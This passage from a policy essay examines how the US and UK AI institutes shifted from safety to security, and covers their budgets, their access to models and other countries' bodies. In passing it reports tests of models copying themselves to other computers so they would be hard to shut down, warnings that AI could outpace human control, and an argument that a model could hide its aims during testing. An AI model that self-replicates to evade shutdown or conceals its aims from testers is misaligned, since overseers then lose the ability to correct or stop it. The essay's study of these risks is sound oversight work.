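Supporters also hope for more money. The White House can request and defend a larger budget more easily than a small office inside NIST can. The Federal Security Agency's health bureaus grew after Roosevelt put them under officials who shared his aims, but they grew because Roosevelt wanted more public health. Trump's White House has wanted faster AI development at least as much as testing. Congress would also have to provide the money, and some of its members are already uneasy about the missing reports.

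The institute has $10 million and no permanent director, so it may have too few people to run its tests if senior staff spend their time on White House business. Critics have not shown that the White House has softened any findings, and the arrangement is too new for anyone to tell from the institute's publications whether it has.

### Promotion, narrowing or starvation

Most of the evidence that the institute has drifted toward promoting American AI comes from its plans. Adoption leads its list of focus areas, and its duties include resisting foreign regulation. The commerce secretary has also used its reports on Chinese models to praise American ones. But some of its findings do not serve that purpose. It found and reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and it described GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model, as only months behind American models.

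Security narrowing fits the duties and most of the published tests better. The institute still covers weapons, hackers and foreign software, but no longer discrimination or fraud. The fit is imperfect because some work on accidents has survived. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon 2026), published in May, sets out how the government might limit the damage to critical services when AI systems fail, and Cihon worked at the institute. The later guide on incidents in training and testing also covers failures that can happen without an attacker. Judging by the list of duties alone, one would expect this work to have ended.

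The institute is best described as starved of resources, because the administration and Congress have given it more duties, companies and models to handle while its funding stayed at $10 million. They have also left it without a permanent head. Its budget was never large, so the shortage comes from added work rather than from a large cut.

These problems probably have different causes. The new duties appeared less than five months after Trump took office, around the time CISA lost staff and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received new orders, so the change of government explains their timing. Rivalry with China helps explain why so many of the reports concern Chinese models, and the focus on adversaries had begun under Biden. But rivalry does not explain the lack of money well, because a government that wanted to follow a competitor's progress closely would have had good reason to pay for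 more than $10 million of testing. The US government also gave the most important new role to the NSA.

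## The UK AI institute and others, 2025 and 2026

Britain left its AI institute with the main responsibility for testing advanced models and gave it far more money than the American institute received. In February 2025, the UK institute dropped "safety" from its name, before the American institute did, but it kept more of its founding work, including research on whether people could lose control of AI systems.

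### From safety to security

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would also work closely with the defense ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

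Under the letter, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle left bias to other programs in his department. One of these, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, had begun with only about £400,000 for a handful of projects.

In a written statement to Parliament titled "AI Security Institute", Kyle presented the new name as a better description of what the staff had "always focussed on". This is only partly right, because the government's 2023 plans also included tests for bias.

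The change narrowed the UK institute's focus to security, but not completely. Kyle wrote that future dangers might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Losing control of a model would be an accident, and the duties the US institute received four months later included no example of an accident.

Britain's relationship with the United States fits the timing of the renaming better than rivalry with China does. Three days before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Rivalry with China is a weak explanation because Kyle, in his statement, called on democracies to maintain their leadership in AI but named no rival, and the new work on fraud and child abuse concerns ordinary criminals.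 Kyle gave a domestic reason for the new name, saying it matched what the public expected of such a body.

### The work since the renaming

The research agenda published in May 2025 is a better guide to the institute's focus than its name. The agenda covered attacks and crime, but also autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, and two kinds of safety research, alignment and control. Alignment research is meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, while control research is meant to prevent harm even if the model has other goals.

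| Concern in 2023 | Work since February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Continues, with closer links to defense and intelligence bodies |
| Bias | No longer a focus |
| Manipulation | Continues, with large experiments on persuasion |
| Weak safeguards | Continues, with tests before and after release |
| Loss of human control | Continues, with tests, alignment research and grants |
| Crime | Has its own team |

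The AI Security Institute's work on persuasion shows that it did not abandon all research on social harms. Its researchers and their colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models, then measured how much the participants' opinions changed. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts, made it more persuasive but also tended to make it less accurate. The study was published in *Science*, and the institute features it on its home page. A campaign could use these methods deliberately, and a company that rewarded its model for winning users over could make it misleading by accident.

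The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, also covers both kinds of danger. Its staff found models that could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of someone with more than ten years' experience. They also tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers, which would make a runaway system hard to shut down. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the best models succeeded in over 60 percent of these tests, although the institute thought it unlikely that they could copy themselves in the real world.

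Like the US institute, the British one compares Chinese models with American ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The US institute got a similar result for GLM-5.2. Britain has no leading national model to advertise, so its agreement is some reassurance that the American result was not just promotion. The two results are not fully independent, though, because American testers also use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

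Much of the institute's most useful work may be less visible. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Developers can fix these flaws before criminals find them. But as with the American institute, outsiders depend on the institute and the companies to reveal what the tests found and whether anyone acted on the results.

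The UK institute's grants lean toward research on accidents. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with support from Canada's institute, charities and several companies. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The institute would have had little reason to pay for this research if it had narrowed its focus entirely to hostile actors.

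### The letter of November 29

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave their bluntest public warning in November 2026, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter described a danger that could arise without an attacker. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and the directors thought that models improving themselves without human involvement had become a much closer prospect in recent months.

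They believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and his office published it the same day.

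This is good evidence that the institute still works on safety in the older sense. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the warning helped Prime Minister Burnham. He was seeking an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 that would cover human control, openness and independent checks. Reporting a serious flaw in a system that ministers had just bought for the health service would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

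### The budget

The public figures for the institute are easy to misread, because some cover one year and others do not.

| Date | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money for the taskforce that became the institute |
| 2025–26 | About £66 million | One year of the institute's work |
| October 2026 | £120 million | An addition to the institute's existing funding |

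The government announced the £120 million just before its annual budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the money covers three years, it will add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60 percent on the 2025–26 figure. If it all arrives in one year, the institute's budget will nearly triple. Inflation of 3 percent would use up only about £2 million of the increase each year, so the institute is plainly not being starved of funds.

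Officials justified the increase by saying the economy would benefit from AI only if public services, businesses and infrastructure could withstand cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers. The announcement also followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those incidents and fear of attackers explain the increase better than a race with China does.

### A separate fund for British companies

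The UK government does much of its AI investing through another body, Sovereign AI, which the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) describes as a £500 million venture fund to help British companies grow. Its first equity investment was in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure. The fund is part of a wider effort to build national capabilities in response to "changing geopolitical realities", so rivalry clearly influenced it.

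Keeping the fund separate protects the institute from a financial conflict of interest. If the institute owned £10 million of shares in a company and its testers found a flaw that would halve the company's value, publishing the result would cost the institute £5 million. Separation also stops officials from taking money out of the testing budget to make an investment, as the Atomic Energy Commission took money from reactor safety research for its fast breeder reactor. The fund and the institute lose little coordination by being separate, since investors rarely need to know how to break a model's safeguards.

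It gives less protection from the people in charge of both. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and also the prime minister's adviser on AI, a job that included supporting economic growth. She gave up both posts to become the institute's vice-chair. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan praised her in a single sentence for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centers. Narayan holds posts in the Cabinet Office, which now houses the institute, and in the business department.

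Ministers also still justify the institute's work partly by its economic value. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, Narayan said the evidence in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* would help Britain gain the benefits of AI for growth and public services. Elizabeth Kelly made a similar argument in 2024, when she said safety would encourage people to adopt AI.

The institute could still take on the job of promoting an industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support British companies that test and certify AI systems, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Inspect could become the industry's standard software, which would give British firms an advantage. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate to allow this.

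Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal that the institute help British testing firms is less worrying than asking it to promote AI itself, because these firms would be selling protection, like the vaccine makers that American biodefense programs pay. But an institute responsible for helping the firms would find it awkward to report that one of them had missed a dangerous flaw. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would not give the institute another promotional job, leading the use of AI in public services.

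### Seventeen days without access

The institute still had no statute establishing it and no legal right to see a model. This became a practical problem on September 1, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a small group of approved organizations. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

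The reason became clearer later that month, when Politico reported that the US national cyber director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had tested them, as recounted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the US would go first "because they're American companies".

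Washington had reversed its request by October 11, 17 days after Politico's story, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Even a short wait can matter, because if a developer allows 30 days for outside tests and American officials take the first 20, the British have ten days left to find flaws and persuade the company to fix them.

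Rivalry affected the British institute in a way not seen in the older agencies. The US government treated unreleased models as national assets to guard even from a close ally. The institute kept its money, staff and mission, but temporarily lost access to the models it existed to test. This resembles starvation, except that the institute was short of models and a foreign government caused the shortage.

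### Ties to the companies it tests

Voluntary access also makes the institute depend on the companies' goodwill. On the day Kyle announced the institute's new name, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on opportunities for using AI. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic supported the Alignment Project from its launch, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the enlarged fund. Amazon also offered researchers up to £5 million in computing credits.

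These arrangements have benefits. Academics can rarely afford experiments on large models, and a developer's engineers know things about its systems that no outside tester could discover in a few weeks. But a company that pays for research can withdraw its support. This could lead the institute to avoid projects likely to end the partnership, which is a greater danger than the company ordering a researcher to change a result.

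The national AI Biosecurity Lab could face the same problem. The government promised it £100 million in the October 2026 package and plans to use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab will need access to powerful models. If developers donate that access as credits, they will help fund a body whose findings could support restrictions on their own products. Buying access at the ordinary price with public money would cost more but leave the lab freer to criticize the developers.

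Former officials' jobs are another connection. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Officials who reviewed the appointment found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the job, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee raised concerns about a global lobbying job for Matt Clifford, who had been the prime minister's AI adviser and was still chairing a government research agency.

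This makes outside scrutiny more important, although it doesn't show that a company has changed any of the institute's findings. Parliament has had trouble providing that scrutiny. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute took almost two months to answer a request to meet members of the committee he chairs, then proposed a date when they would be away. The institute gave evidence on October 13, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had described their safety concerns and four developers had answered questions.

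### Calls for legal powers

By then the institute's lack of power had become a political issue. Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in Parliament's House magazine. Taylor credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on powerful AI agents, but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

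Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models, a power to stop dangerous activity, mandatory incident reports and a definition of acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West had criticized the lack of such a definition, and a power to stop a model would be hard to use fairly without one.

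In September, Parliament's human rights committee had proposed a different solution, a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's inquiry covered discrimination, so a new body could take up the subject that the institute had dropped. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues instead for making the AI institute more independent of ministers without turning it into a regulator.

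The government has not committed itself. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The House of Lords Library notes that Britain has no law specifically about AI and relies on existing laws and voluntary principles.

A power to obtain models would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that wanted British customers would probably comply. But Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, so it could have avoided the condition by keeping the model out of Britain. A British law also could not stop the White House from pressing American companies to wait.

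Even full access would not settle every safety question. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests of behavior can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that conceals its aim during a test gives the same answers as one that never had it. They want developers to let testers examine a model's internal calculations as well, although they accept that methods for interpreting them are still immature.

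Rost rates the institute on six measures taken from political theory. The lowest rating, "failing", is for the institute's ability to correct or stop a dangerous system. Rost rates its accountability "adequate" because it publishes reports and tools and answers to Parliament. Rost acknowledges that these are one researcher's judgments, but the "failing" rating is hard to dispute while companies can refuse tests and ignore the results.

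### Institutes in other countries

Other governments chose different names, powers and hosts for their institutions. The table describes each one at its founding and lists the money or staff announced for it.

| Body | Host and legal position | Main duties | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute (2024) | Agency under the economy ministry, no regulatory powers | Testing methods, guidance and standards | Paid through its host |
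| South Korea's AI Safety Institute (2024) | State electronics research institute, later with a basis in law | Risk assessment, testing and research | Paid through its host |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute (2024) | University research center, no regulatory powers | Testing, safer model design and checks on content | S$50 million for the center |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | Industry department, no regulatory powers | Research and testing with universities and other institutes | C$50 million over five years |
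| India's AI Safety Institute (2025) | National AI program, no regulatory powers | Research and tools through a network of universities | Part of the program's safety budget |
| EU AI Office (2024) | European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | Enforcing rules on general-purpose models, and supporting innovation | More than 140 staff planned |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (2025) | Network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies | Research and representing China abroad | No budget announced at launch |

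By the end of 2025, none of the five national institutes at the top of the table had followed the American and British institutes in removing "safety" from its name. The names are weak evidence of how much their governments valued protection, because an institute can keep a protective name and mission while a much larger program beside it promotes the technology. Canada's C$50 million for its institute was about 2 percent of a C$2.4 billion AI package that mostly paid for computing power. India allotted about 0.2 percent of its national AI program to safe and trusted AI.

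Unlike the British institute, South Korea's has a legal basis that a minister cannot abolish by announcement, because the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute. The Act is meant to develop the AI industry as well as to build trust in it. Singapore relies more on voluntary tests. Its AI Verify system turns broad principles into specific tests and questions. Seth and Sankarapu consider it the strongest of the seven arrangements they compare, although it cannot rule out hidden aims either.

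The EU AI Office has the clearest dual mandate. It is supposed to support European AI companies and research while enforcing the AI Act on the most capable models. It also has much more power than the institutes, because the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue. The Act set August 2026 as the earliest date for enforcement against these developers.

Rost rates the European system higher than the British one for its ability to correct dangerous products, but finds that national authorities started slowly. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both required authorities. The European Union has also postponed some of the Act's other duties, partly to reduce the burden on companies trying to compete. Pressure for competitiveness can therefore weaken protection by delaying the law, even when the office responsible for the law keeps its mission.

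China's counterpart is the hardest to classify. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. When it began, it had no clear government role in testing models. Its Chinese name puts development before *anquan* (safety or security), while its English name reverses the order. Under either name, promoting AI was part of its purpose from the start, so work to advance Chinese AI would not be mission drift.

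In December 2025, the international network of institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name describes a method instead of a danger. That may help countries with different priorities cooperate, because a government that dislikes the word "safety" can still want reliable tests. The new name also commits members to less, since they can measure a model's sales potential as easily as its ability to cause harm.

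Rost argues that the network weakened because the United States withdrew from joint testing, leaving members' coordination increasingly in name only. This seems too strong, since the US institute was still contributing to the network's advice in 2026. But the institute was also there to advocate for American interests, so members may now find it easier to agree on how to test than on what to do about the results.

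### Is there a common retreat?

Seth and Sankarapu see these changes as part of a wider "verification retreat". They point to the renaming of the British and American institutes and to the international summit titles, which changed from "Safety" in Britain in 2023 to "Action" in Paris and then "Impact" in Delhi. They also argue that some leading AI companies, though not Anthropic, cut back their most ambitious research into how models work internally. Rost argues more narrowly that the British institute lost part of its mandate and the international network lost much of its purpose.

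Seth and Sankarapu think that the rush to release products, competition between countries, and the convenience of existing methods all favor simple tests over deeper checks. The last of these resembles the multitask model. Governments may then write the simple tests into their rules, and later rules may copy them. Seth and Sankarapu do not claim to have proved that this happened.

They also make a concession about the renamings and summits: "Each shift has an independent cause". If so, the common direction could be partly a coincidence. If three changes were independent and each was equally likely to move toward safety or away from it, all three would move away one time in eight. That is unusual, but not rare enough to show that they had a single cause.

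The changes were probably less independent than the concession implies. Trump's return to office led to the American renaming and may have influenced the British one. If so, two of the changes partly reflect the same election, and the pattern is weaker evidence of a general tendency among safety institutes.

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India each founded a national institute with "safety" in its name, and only two of the seven had dropped the word by the end of 2025. Seth and Sankarapu discuss AI rules in South Korea, Singapore and India, but their account of the retreat mentions only the two institutes that changed. Those two are the most important because they have tested the leading American models, but they are not evidence of what usually happens.

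The British case also fits the claim poorly. Seth and Sankarapu describe a common move away from checking for catastrophic dangers before release, at least in how governments present their policies. When Kyle renamed the institute, he did nearly the opposite, dropping bias from its work and focusing it on the gravest dangers. Seth and Sankarapu also note that the institute and other outside testers had gained more access to models before release. Their paper appeared in May 2026, before the institute temporarily lost some of that access, received another £120 million and told the prime minister that AI might outpace human control.
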